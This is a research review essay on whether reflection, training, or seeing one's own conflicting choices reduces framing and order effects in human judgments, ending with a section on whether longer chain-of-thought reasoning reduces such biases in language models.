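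The experiments are also relevant to Mandel's "at least" reading of the disease problem. Mandel and Kapler added "exactly" to the options and still found a framing effect. In the first experiment, 75% chose the sure option under the "keep" wording and 51% under the "lose" wording.

### Philosophers who know about framing

If training in careful thought protects anyone from framing effects, it should protect philosophers, many of whom have read about the disease problem. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy (94% had PhDs) and 921 similarly educated people from other fields.

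The researchers asked a random half of the participants to give considered answers and to think of arguments for and against the position that first attracted them. They also asked them to consider how they might respond to "different ways of describing the case", which comes close to naming the bias. After each scenario, these participants had to wait 15 seconds with the text still on the screen before they could see the question, and could then take as long as they liked. The control group received no instructions about how carefully to think.

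Everyone read two scenarios modeled on the disease problem, one about a disease expected to kill 800 people and one about a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. One scenario described the options in terms of lives saved and the other in terms of deaths, in random order. The instructions slowed people down. The median time for the first scenario was 77 seconds in the reflection group compared with 45 in the control group, and for the second it was 59 compared with 33. For some other moral dilemmas in the same study, the median time on the first dilemma was 98 seconds in the reflection group compared with 49 in the control group.

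In the first scenario, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when they read about deaths, compared with 32% when they read about lives saved. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. These percentages combine the reflection and control groups because the researchers found no sign that the wording affected them differently.

The case against reflection therefore rests on the absence of interactions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the gap between wordings was smaller for philosophers than for other academics, smaller for people instructed to reflect, or smaller only for philosophers instructed to reflect. They found none of these patterns. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger than the other academics', but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

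A study may also find no interaction because it was too small to detect one. When they compared philosophers with others, Schwitzgebel and Cushman had a 95% chance of detecting an interaction with an odds ratio of 1.23. Because of how they coded their variables, this means that the change in wording would have to multiply the odds of gambling by about 2.3 times as much in one group as in the other. For example, the change might shift the share of people who gamble by 46 percentage points in one group and 28 in the other. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference, such as 46 points in one group and 38 in the other.

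Philosophical training and an extra half minute of thought don't remove most of the framing effect in problems like these, but they might reduce it a little. The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who write that they are still inclined to believe that people with enough expertise, stable opinions and encouragement to reflect would not be swayed much.

The evidence about specific knowledge is weaker. Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects or loss aversion (the tendency for losses to weigh more heavily than equal gains), 26% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, and 13% claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller framing effects. But the comparisons involved far fewer people, and they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the odds ratio only if it was at least roughly threefold to fivefold. Experts could be half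 as susceptible as their colleagues without the difference showing up in data like these.

### What happened in the second scenario

The wording of the first scenario affected people's answers to the second. Participants who had read about a disease in terms of lives saved then read about a meltdown in terms of deaths, or the reverse. In every group, answers to the second scenario shifted toward those that the opposite wording had produced among people who read it first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's odds ratios imply that roughly 60% took the gamble in the second scenario under either wording, compared with about 80% under one wording and 40% under the other in the first.

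These second answers showed almost no framing effect because the first wording was still influencing people, and its influence roughly canceled that of the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that this counts against the "at least" reading, which predicts the same gap in both scenarios. It is also stronger evidence of carryover than a repeated answer to the same problem, because the first wording affected answers to a different story.

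### Hurrying, slowing down and seeing both wordings

Fifteen seconds is a short time to reflect, and perhaps people at their normal pace already do most of the thinking that would help. An experiment can test this by hurrying some people and slowing others down. *Framing, Fast and Slow*, a research poster by Lawson, Larrick and colleagues, reports such an experiment with 1,846 participants and two sessions at least a day apart. The researchers assigned people to a fast, slow or control condition and gave everyone both wordings of problems covering six types of framing. One problem described a man's diet as either 80% non-dessert calories or 20% dessert calories and asked how healthy he was. Some participants saw the two wordings on different days, while others saw them side by side.

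When people saw the wordings on separate days, the slow group was more consistent than the fast group, but neither differed significantly from the control group. When they saw the wordings side by side, the fast group was less consistent than the control group, and the slow group was not more consistent than the control group. The results on pace therefore support the poster's subtitle, "Deliberative thinking increases consistency across frames", only when the comparison is with hurried people.

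Hurrying might also reduce consistency by making people careless. A person who clicks at random on a two-option problem will contradict herself half the time, however the problem is worded. Carelessness may not be the whole explanation, since other experiments have found that time pressure enlarges the framing effect in choices between gambles. But the poster's measure of consistency can't distinguish carelessness from a larger framing effect. The same problem affects its finding that people who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test and on a test of numeracy were more consistent, even across days. They may be less susceptible to framing or may just answer less erratically.

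People were more consistent when they saw both wordings together, but their choices still depended on which wording came first. In a separate study, Lawson and colleagues put both wordings on the same page and varied their order. When the version about gains came first, more people chose the sure option under both wordings. The two groups had the same information, so the difference must come from the order. Lawson and colleagues conclude that people anchor on the first wording they read and make their second answer fit it.

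Extra thinking time seems to help little with other errors too. In *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, three of the same researchers (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2020) tested 1,706 people on statistical mistakes such as base-rate neglect, which is ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. Encouraging people to think slowly had only a limited benefit over a control condition.

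### How wording can shape the reasons people find

According to query theory, the wording of a problem influences which reasons come to mind. If so, thinking longer won't do much good. Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) applied the theory to the disease problem in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*.

According to query theory, people compare two options by searching memory for reasons to take one and then for reasons to take the other. The first search makes the second harder. They therefore find more reasons for the option they start with, and tend to choose it. The word "saved" makes the sure program attractive, so readers start by thinking of reasons for it. When the description says that people will certainly "die", the same program is unpleasant, so readers start with the gamble and its chance that nobody dies. Two people could think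 about the same facts for equally long and end up with different arguments.

In their first experiment, Wall and colleagues asked 180 people to write down their thoughts before choosing between a sure program and a gamble. Participants listed about four thoughts each and later labeled each one as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programs. On average, people who read the "saved" version listed 1.18 more thoughts favoring the sure program than favoring the gamble, compared with 0.41 more for those who read the "die" version. People who read "saved" also tended to list the thoughts favoring the sure program earlier. This difference in order fell just short of significance, but it was clear in another experiment that used a more vivid scenario about children with Ebola, with photographs. In both experiments, the order and balance of people's thoughts statistically accounted for much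 of the effect of wording on their choices.

This doesn't prove that the thoughts produced the choices, because participants could have chosen a program immediately and then written down reasons for it. So in another experiment Wall and colleagues controlled the order, telling 584 people which program to argue for first. For some, the order matched what query theory expects the wording to produce (the sure program first for "saved", the gamble first for "die"), and for others it was reversed. The "saved" wording multiplied the odds of choosing the sure program by about 5.8 in the matching order and about 2 in the reversed order. The researchers repeated this with the Ebola version and got almost the same result.

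The order of the arguments therefore affects the choice, which supports the theory. But reversing the order didn't remove the framing effect, and even if it had, that wouldn't show that people had corrected an error. Being told to argue for the sure program first is another irrelevant influence. When the wording favors the gamble, the two influences partly cancel out, so a person could make a less biased choice without noticing either.

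Query theory offers a plausible explanation of why writing a rationale did so little for LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, who could start with the option they already favored. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's instructions may have had a similar weakness, because the researchers asked people to think of arguments for and against the position that first attracted them, which already depended on the wording. It is less clear why the request to consider other descriptions didn't help. Some participants may have ignored it, and others may have tried to imagine another wording only after building a case for one answer.

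A few experiments have found that deliberation reduces framing effects. Mandel and Kapler describe one in which people listed the advantages and disadvantages of every medical treatment before choosing, which reduced the effect. This result is consistent with query theory, since making such a list leads people to look for reasons on both sides. LeBoeuf and Shafir discuss another in which people contemplated a problem for 50 minutes before choosing and explaining their choice. The framing effect in the disease problem shrank, but a gap of 18 percentage points remained. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that the long wait may also have distracted people from the original wording, in which case forgetting may explain part of the reduction.

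### Changing a moral view without escaping the bias

Reflection can change what people think about a moral question while leaving them just as open to irrelevant influences. The best evidence comes from the other dilemmas in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, versions of the trolley problem in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one scenario, someone flips a switch that diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In the other, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker into its path or, for half the participants, by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated how morally good or bad each action was.

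In the control group, 54% of people gave the same rating to diverting the boxcar and putting someone in front of it, compared with 39% of those told to reflect. So the instructions made people more likely to see a moral difference between the two actions.

But the order in which people read the scenarios still mattered. When they compared the switch with pushing the hiker, 24% rated the two actions equally if they read about the switch first, and 45% if they read about it second. Reflection did not significantly reduce this order effect. Order also affected professors who specialized in ethics. Across both versions, 26% of them rated the two actions equally when the switch came first and 56% when it came second. This 30-point gap was larger than the gap among other philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

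Moral philosophers disagree about whether reflection improved the judgments, because they disagree about whether pushing is worse than diverting. They can still see the order effect as a problem, since hardly anyone thinks the wrongness of pushing a man depends on which story came first.

Biased judgments about cases might also affect the principles people use to check those judgments. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect (62% or 46% endorsed it, depending on the order). The 2015 study did not replicate this result (59% and 62%), but it had too few philosophers in comparable conditions to show whether the effect is real. If it is real, it is a problem for reflective equilibrium, because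 people would be adjusting their judgments to fit principles they had adopted partly because of the order of the cases.

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether reflection makes people more responsive to good arguments. Participants read about a brother and sister who secretly have consensual sex using contraception, along with either a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. Those who had to think for two minutes were more accepting after the strong argument than after the weak one, while the quality of the argument made little difference to people who answered right away.

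This result needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence. Even if it is, being moved more by a strong argument than by a weak one is surely part of reflecting well, but it is a different ability from resisting the effect of how a case is described. The experiment didn't vary the description of the siblings, so it can't show whether two minutes of thought would make people less sensitive to it. Someone could follow a good argument closely and still be swayed by whether the story says "made love" or "had sex".

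### Training people to avoid a bias

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave 290 graduate students a single training session against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The students also had to solve a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told them it was related to the training. Their course schedules determined whether they took the training before or after the case.

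Students who had already been trained were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the hypothesis suggested by the case. Their schedules did not assign them to groups truly at random, so the groups could have differed in other ways. But the design is unusually good in one respect. While working on the case, the students got no reminder to watch for bias and no cue comparable to a second wording, so any effect of the training had to come from what they retained.

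The training targeted confirmation bias, and it may not carry over to framing. A person who wants to avoid confirmation bias can learn to ask what evidence would count against her favorite hypothesis. The closest equivalent for framing would be to rewrite "400 people will die" as "200 people will live" before choosing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave their participants a hint to do something like this, but no practice or feedback. They suggest that training with feedback, or changing how the options are presented, might work better. To test such training, a researcher could have people practice the rewriting with feedback, give each of them one wording of an unfamiliar problem some weeks later, and check whether the wording affects their answers less than it affects those of an untrained group.

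## Experiments that show people their own conflicting judgments

A person can think longer about one version of a problem and still not know what she would have said about the other version. Some economists have therefore shown people their own conflicting choices and let them decide what to do. Most of this work uses lotteries for small sums of money, where a researcher can say exactly which choices conflict. It comes close to repeating Savage's experience, but with people who, unlike him, didn't write the axioms.

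### Choosing a rule, breaking it and reconciling the two

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, to choose rules before they chose any lotteries. Each rule was shown as a picture in which colored circles stood for unspecified lotteries with prizes between $0 and $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for them. Participants had at least 30 seconds to look at a rule before deciding whether to have it applied or make that last choice themselves.

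This decision could affect their pay, because a roll of dice at the end picked one decision from the experiment to count. If it concerned a rule the participant had accepted, the researchers asked her for the initial choices, applied the rule and paid out the resulting lottery. Someone who accepted a bad rule could get a lottery she didn't want. People also tend to dislike handing over their choices, so accepting a rule is stronger evidence of approval than ticking "agree" on a questionnaire.

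Six of the eighteen rules were standard axioms of decision theory. Another six were controls that stated the opposite of those axioms. For instance, one said that if you choose A over B and B over C, the experimenters will choose C over A. The controls could identify people who would accept anything an experimenter offered, or who just wanted fewer decisions to make. The other six rules were meaningless filler.

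Participants then faced 33 lottery problems, adapted from experiments that had produced many violations. One problem offered a 20% chance of $10 or a 40% chance of $6. Another added a third lottery, a 20% chance of $7. The third lottery is worse than the first, but adding it can make the first look better. Anyone who chooses the $6 lottery from the two options but the $10 lottery from the three violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

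In the last stage, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their lottery choices on one screen, with a note on which options would have followed the rule. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

| Rule | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
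| Irrelevant alternatives: an extra option should not reverse a choice between two others | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance: take the lottery with the better chance of beating any given amount | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity: if A over B and B over C, then A over C | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options should not reverse a choice | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
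| Branch independence: replacing a part that both options share should not reverse a choice | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same pair comes up again | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| All six | about 85% | 11% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both things or changed their lotteries in a way that still broke the rule.)

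People clearly wanted to follow these rules, but accepting one did not make them more likely to follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Once people saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they were much more likely to change their lottery choices than to drop the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck count these changes as corrections of what were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Infante and colleagues had objected that Savage merely trusted one of his preferences more than another. The same is true of these participants, but they were free to drop the rule instead and seldom did.

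The large share who kept both is harder to interpret, and the dominance rule is a good place to look because it has a clear right answer. In one problem from Nielsen and Rehbeck, the options were:

- A: a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75
- B: a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75

If you order each lottery's outcomes from worst to best, B always pays at least as much as A. It pays 25 cents more in one 5% slice of the probability, 75 cents more in another, and the same everywhere else. But A looks better if you compare the two lists line by line, because one line shows $9 for A and $1.50 for B. Of the 59 people who had accepted the dominance rule and still chose A, 20 changed their choice to fit the rule, 11 dropped the rule, and 27 kept both the rule and their choice.

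Many of these 27 people probably didn't follow the explanation of the conflict or couldn't be bothered, since it is hard to believe that they all understood it and approved of both sides. Fatigue probably played some part too. People left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. So when people see their conflicting answers and keep them, we can't assume that they have thought about them and endorsed them.

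### Re-analysis and replication

The control rules help test whether some people revise their choices to fit any rule they have accepted, however silly. When participants resolved a conflict, they sided with a standard rule 79% of the time and with a control rule only 36%.

That comparison pools six rules and gives more weight to those with more lottery questions. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) redid it rule by rule for the Grenoble Replication Games, an event for rechecking published research. It found that people revised significantly more often for the standard rule than for its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

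Bayle and colleagues take this to mean that people see violations of those two rules as mistakes, and they find no such evidence for the other four. But few people accepted the control rules, so some of the comparisons rely on very few conflicts. For the consistency rule, participants changed their lotteries in 79% of 52 conflicts, but the only comparison is with seven conflicts under the opposite rule. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge the problem for this rule.

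The evidence on independence is better because Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested that rule online with 500 people. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite also in 31%.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans recruited online. The main finding held up, since people corrected 21% of their violations of the standard rule on average and 7% of their violations of its opposite, but these rates were lower than the 71% and 17% in the original laboratory data. In the laboratory, 12% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which reverses its own choices, while 51% did online. Many online participants probably weren't following the pictures, which may help explain the lower correction rates.

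Bayle and colleagues suggest that people struggle to recognize violations of the more complex rules, especially those that involve mixing lotteries. They also suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it as a standard. These explanations are in tension, because someone who can't see that she has broken a rule hasn't rejected it.

### People who never wanted the rule

In the original design, people who declined a rule got no chance to revise their choices under it. This leaves out the most obvious deliberate violators, people who don't want the rule and are content to break it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) let everyone review all the choices relevant to each rule, whether or not anything conflicted. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and removed the control rules, which may have made the standard ones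 look sensible by comparison.

The 237 main participants, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, saw lotteries that gave them a possible reason to break the rules. In this example, a random number decides which column applies.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Lottery 1 is slightly better by the dominance rule. Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 offers a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 offers 38%. Still, a person who chooses lottery 1 and lands in the last column gets nothing and knows she would have won €30 with lottery 2. She might accept slightly worse odds to avoid that regret.

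Fewer people accepted the rules this time: 83% for dominance, 68% for transitivity, 54% for consistency and 40% for branch independence. Consistency was a more demanding rule here, since it covered lotteries with the same odds but a different arrangement of columns. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant ultimately accepted and followed the rule, and intentional if the participant ultimately declined the rule and still broke it. About a quarter of the 948 person-rule pairs fit either definition. Of those, 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes, roughly the reverse of what Nielsen and Rehbeck had concluded.

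Much of the disagreement comes from who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had declined a rule at the start, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, including a drop from 45% to 13% for dominance.

Excluding these people hides some deliberate violations, but including them can count accidental violations as deliberate. As Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has little reason to let it determine her choice. If she then breaks the rule by accident and changes nothing, Herweg and colleagues classify the violation as intentional. If she had accepted the rule and changed nothing, they would have put her in a residual category for unclear cases.

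To address whether fatigue could explain their result, Herweg and colleagues point out that participants had changed their minds about the rule in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. These changes of mind are decent evidence of reflection in those 29%. In the other 71%, participants had declined the rule from the beginning, and it is hard to tell whether they rejected it or just preferred to choose for themselves.

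Another 112 participants saw the same lotteries with the prizes listed in order of size. None of them violated dominance, compared with 52% of the main group. This layout made the better lottery easy to spot and didn't draw attention to what the other lottery would have paid. For the other three rules, the ratio of intentional violations to mistakes stayed about the same.

### Hearing the argument for a rule

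An older method is to argue with people about a particular choice. Slovic and Tversky (1974) gave participants problems like the ones Allais gave Savage, showed them arguments for and against their choices, and let them choose again. Few changed their minds. The study had only 29 participants and no real money at stake, but Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated it to modern standards. Bayle and colleagues report that violations of independence again persisted after people read Savage's argument.

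This conflicts less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's results than it first appears to. Their participants changed their lotteries in only 34% of conflicts over independence, one of the lowest rates for any rule. The remaining difference may come from whether people hear a reason to break the rule. A picture with colored circles doesn't give one, but Allais's defenders can argue that a certain $500,000 is worth having precisely because it is certain. Someone who knows that argument can keep her original choices without being confused or lazy.

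If this is right, people should be more willing to revise their judgments when they have no such reason. That should usually be true when they have judged two descriptions of the same option differently.

### Conflicts between descriptions of the same options

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, come closest to testing this. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, many in more than one form. For example, students chose between a safer and a riskier investment whose outcomes depended on two chance events in a row, and also between the same investments with the probabilities already multiplied together. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26% had initially chosen differently in the two versions.

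The researchers put a student's two answers on one screen and had her say whether matching answers or different ones made sense. Students who wanted to revise could change one answer or both.

Among the students who attended both sessions, conflicts between different presentations of equivalent choices (framing conflicts) fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Circular preferences, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A within a single presentation, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students resolved most of both kinds of conflict, but a larger proportion of the circular preferences.

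The exception was a rule that Benjamin and colleagues call Irrelevance of Background Counterfactuals, which roughly means that a choice should not depend on what would have happened in circumstances that didn't arise. Conflicts over this rule did not decline at any stage of either session. Thoughts of what might have been also drive regret, and people may feel that they are a real reason to choose differently. The exception therefore fits the idea that people keep a conflict when they see some value in it.

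These results are the best support in this group of experiments for the view that people correct framing effects once they notice them, but they have limits. A diagram of a two-stage gamble has none of the emotional pull of "400 people will die". The 8.4% was measured at the end of the second session, after repeated prompting, so we can't infer from it how the students would choose on their own a month later. We also can't tell from a fall in conflicts which answer people gave up. If they tended to keep whichever one they had given first, the fall would reflect anchoring on the first frame.

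### Wanting to look consistent

People may revise conflicting answers for reasons other than recognizing a mistake. A student who is shown that her answers disagree may change them because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, or because she doesn't want to look foolish.

The control rules allow a rough estimate of how many revisions come from a general readiness to follow any rule one has accepted. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment, people changed their lottery choices to fit a standard rule in 47% of conflicts and to fit a control rule in 20%. If the 20% represents that general readiness, it could account for slightly less than half of the revisions made to fit standard rules. The same calculation would account for a third of the revisions in the replication by Bayle and colleagues (7% out of 21%) and all of them in the online test of independence.

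People who accept an absurd rule might be unusually compliant or confused. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had accepted both a standard rule and its opposite, the control rule. These people changed their lottery choices in 40% of conflicts with the standard rule and 19% of conflicts with the control rule, so the difference remained.

But the control rules can't capture the whole effect, because a person who only wants to look sensible can respond just like someone who sincerely believes in the respectable rule. Both will abandon an absurd rule and change their choices to fit a respectable one.

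Benjamin and colleagues used a different control, inviting students about half the time to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% when their answers conflicted, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked again. They may still have wanted to look consistent, which this control can't test because students whose answers already agreed had nothing to fix.

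Paying people for their revised choices gives them a reason to choose what they want, but the incentive is small. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's problems, the options differed by less than $1.75 on average in expected payout, and only one decision in the whole experiment counted. A better sign of sincerity is the 46% of participants who, for at least one rule, said they would rather have their reconciled choices count than receive an extra dollar. That answer could affect their payout, though it doesn't show whether they expected better lotteries or just liked the idea of being consistent.

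Two results from the online experiment suggest deference. Participants who did poorly on a longer version of the Cognitive Reflection Test were about twice as likely to change their lotteries to fit the independence rule as to drop the rule (36% compared with 17%), while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. People who changed their lotteries also typically made their first click much sooner than those who dropped the rule. If revising toward the rule came mainly from careful thought, we would expect the opposite of both results.

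A more charitable reading is that some participants may have been unsure of their choices and glad to have a rule to settle them. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest to make, and switched them all back. Even so, using a rule this way is closer to taking advice than to discovering an error.

### From lotteries to moral judgments

The disease problem is a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, so the same method could work there with few changes. Researchers could ask people if they accept the rule that a choice between medical programs should not depend on whether the outcomes are described as survivors or deaths. They could then collect answers to both versions and show people any conflict between their answers.

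Most people would probably accept the rule. If they said in a survey that wording or order is morally irrelevant, that would be evidence that they reject its influence in principle. The lottery experiments suggest that their answers would be poor evidence of what they do, because people who accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who declined it.

Researchers can only find out how many people a frame sways by comparing each person's answers under both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of framing effect in *Moral Framing Effects Within Subjects*. They argue that comparisons between groups cannot give an accurate estimate, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Demaree-Cotton's estimate that about 80% of judgments stay the same is therefore less reassuring, because she based it on differences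 between groups.

People sometimes change their answers even when the frame stays the same. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 46% of those who accepted the consistency rule broke it at least once, even though the two problems were identical. This rate is unusually high because the researchers had picked lotteries that people find about equally attractive. But some people will also change their minds about a moral case between Monday and Wednesday for no particular reason. A within-subjects study needs a group that reads the same wording twice, so that researchers can subtract these changes.

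Order effects are harder to show people in their own judgments, because someone who has judged the switch case and then the footbridge case can't judge them in the other order as if for the first time. Researchers can wait a few weeks and reverse the order, but she may remember her earlier answers. They can also show her that people who saw the reverse order answered differently, but those aren't her own judgments, and she can easily conclude that the order affected them but not her.

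Comparing two moral cases can also change a judgment without correcting it. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia and colleagues asked people about a drug company that raises the price of a medicine and one that sells the medicine to another firm, which raises the price even more. People who judged only one case were harsher on the company that raised the price itself, while people who compared the cases were harsher on the company that sold the drug. The second judgment tracks the harm to patients, which is a reason to call it the corrected one. But the comparison makes the prices stand out, and someone who thinks that doing harm yourself is worse than letting another firm do it could say that this distracts people from what matters.

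Schwitzgebel and Cushman's trolley cases raise the same difficulty, since someone who judges pushing a person worse than diverting the trolley, and refuses to change her mind, may be right. The lottery results therefore apply best to cases that differ only in wording, where the two descriptions can be shown to be equivalent and comparing them cannot exaggerate or hide a real difference.

The pressure to look consistent is likely to be stronger in moral cases, because conflicting answers about who should die are much more embarrassing than conflicting answers about $6 and $10. Researchers also can't pay people for getting a moral judgment right. They could instead include pairs of cases that differ in something important, such as the number of deaths, and invite people to reconsider those too. If people make their answers to these pairs match as readily as they do when only the wording differs,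 they are seeking consistency for its own sake.

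## Experiments that turn a model's reasoning on or lengthen it

Some language models have settings that turn off the chain of thought or limit its length, so researchers can have the same model answer the same question with no written reasoning, a little or a lot. Turning it off comes close to making the model answer without thinking at all. Psychologists can't do that with people, though they can hurry them or slow them down. If reasoning in a model does what dual-process theory expects of slow thinking in a person, irrelevant wording should affect the model's answers less as the reasoning gets longer.

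These experiments mostly use business decisions, sums of money and gambles. They measure whether a model's answers change, which is only one part of reflective correction. But if wording affects a model's answers just as much after reasoning as before, the reasoning has not corrected them.

### Measuring how much a model reasoned

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports the most direct of these tests. Kraishan took 30 short scenarios about management decisions from a larger benchmark, five for each of six biases known from research on people. Each scenario has a control version and a treatment version, which adds something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number or a description in terms of losses. The model answers each version on a scale with 7 or 11 options. Seven models from four families answered every version ten times at each setting, in 12,350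 calls.

Developers change many things between model generations, so a difference between an older model and a newer reasoning model is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Kraishan cites a 2023 study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive errors found in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, before reasoning models existed. Kraishan instead compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 thinking model kept reasoning even when told not to, so Kraishan compared them with two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct. These related models were trained separately, so a difference from them could come from something other than reasoning.

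Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model actually used.

| Model | Average used at limit of 1,024 | At 4,096 | At 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 thinking | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within the limit, and it rarely came near it. The service that passed the requests on to the developers converted the limit for GPT-5.1 into a general level of effort, which was the same for all three limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weren't bound by the limit. At the lowest setting, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and 52% of Qwen3's went over it. A researcher who recorded only the requested limits would have reported an eightfold increase in reasoning that never happened. Kraishan instead used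 the recorded tokens as the dose of reasoning.

### The signed bias score

Let C be the average option that a model picks in the control version and T the average in the treatment version, on a scale with n options. Kraishan's signed bias score is

s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

where k is 1 if the bias would move people up the scale and −1 if it would move them down. Suppose a model's average answer on an 11-point scale is 5.0 without an irrelevant high number and 6.6 with it. The bias predicts a move upward, so s is 1.6 divided by 10, or 0.16. If the average fell to 3.4 instead, s would be −0.16.

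The magnitude, |s|, ignores direction and is 0.16 in both cases. Both measures are necessary because a model whose answer rises by 0.16 in one scenario and falls by 0.16 in another has an average signed score of zero, even though an irrelevant detail changed both answers.

### Reasoning did not reduce the bias

In all four families, the reasoning model had a slightly larger average magnitude than its relative. The pooled difference was +0.031 (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074), which could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The average magnitude for the non-reasoning OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen models was between 0.24 and 0.29, so a reduction of more than about 4% from reasoning would fall outside the interval. This is much more informative than the results for philosophers, where the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit. However, the difference is averaged over six biases, so an increase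 in one could hide a reduction in another.

Random variation can also push the magnitude above zero, but never below it. If a model's answers on an 11-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points from one run to the next, comparing two averages of ten answers gives a magnitude of about 0.05 even when the treatment has no effect. A reasoning model could therefore look slightly more biased only because its answers vary more.

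Longer reasoning didn't help either. For Claude, the magnitude rose by 0.003 with each doubling of reasoning tokens, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of the other three models showed a reliable decline. GPT-5.1's magnitude rose (p = .018), but the model used about the same number of tokens at every setting above zero, so this result effectively compares some reasoning with none.

The experiment covered a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Only Claude's reasoning grew much as the limit rose, and it still averaged no more than 620 tokens. No model averaged more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario. None of the seven was a flagship model of late 2026, so the flat line is weak evidence about newer models or much longer reasoning.

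### Anchoring and framing moved in opposite directions

| Bias, as it appears in people | Average signed score | Reliable across the five scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it | +0.163 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | No |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | No |
| Escalation of commitment: putting more into a failing plan because of past investment | −0.070 | No |
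| Availability: judging something likely because examples come easily to mind | −0.035 | No |

Every model showed anchoring in the same direction as people, and the effect was as strong with the most reasoning as with none. In the framing test, the change in wording moved answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people. This is still a framing effect, but a test for only the human pattern would miss it.

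The reversal deserves some suspicion, because Malberg and colleagues, who built the benchmark, found mostly human-like biases with it. Kraishan lists several differences in method that might explain the disagreement but can't say which one does. Kraishan also argues that sampling of scenarios alone would not make the direction uniform across seven models. But all seven answered the same five framing scenarios, so any oddity in those scenarios would affect every model. A mistake in applying the benchmark's codes for which direction counts as biased and which answer scales to flip would also affect every model. Kraishan reports applying the codes as specified, and only the surprising result suggests a mistake. It would still be worth checking, since a wrongly flipped scale would distort the magnitudes as well as the signs.

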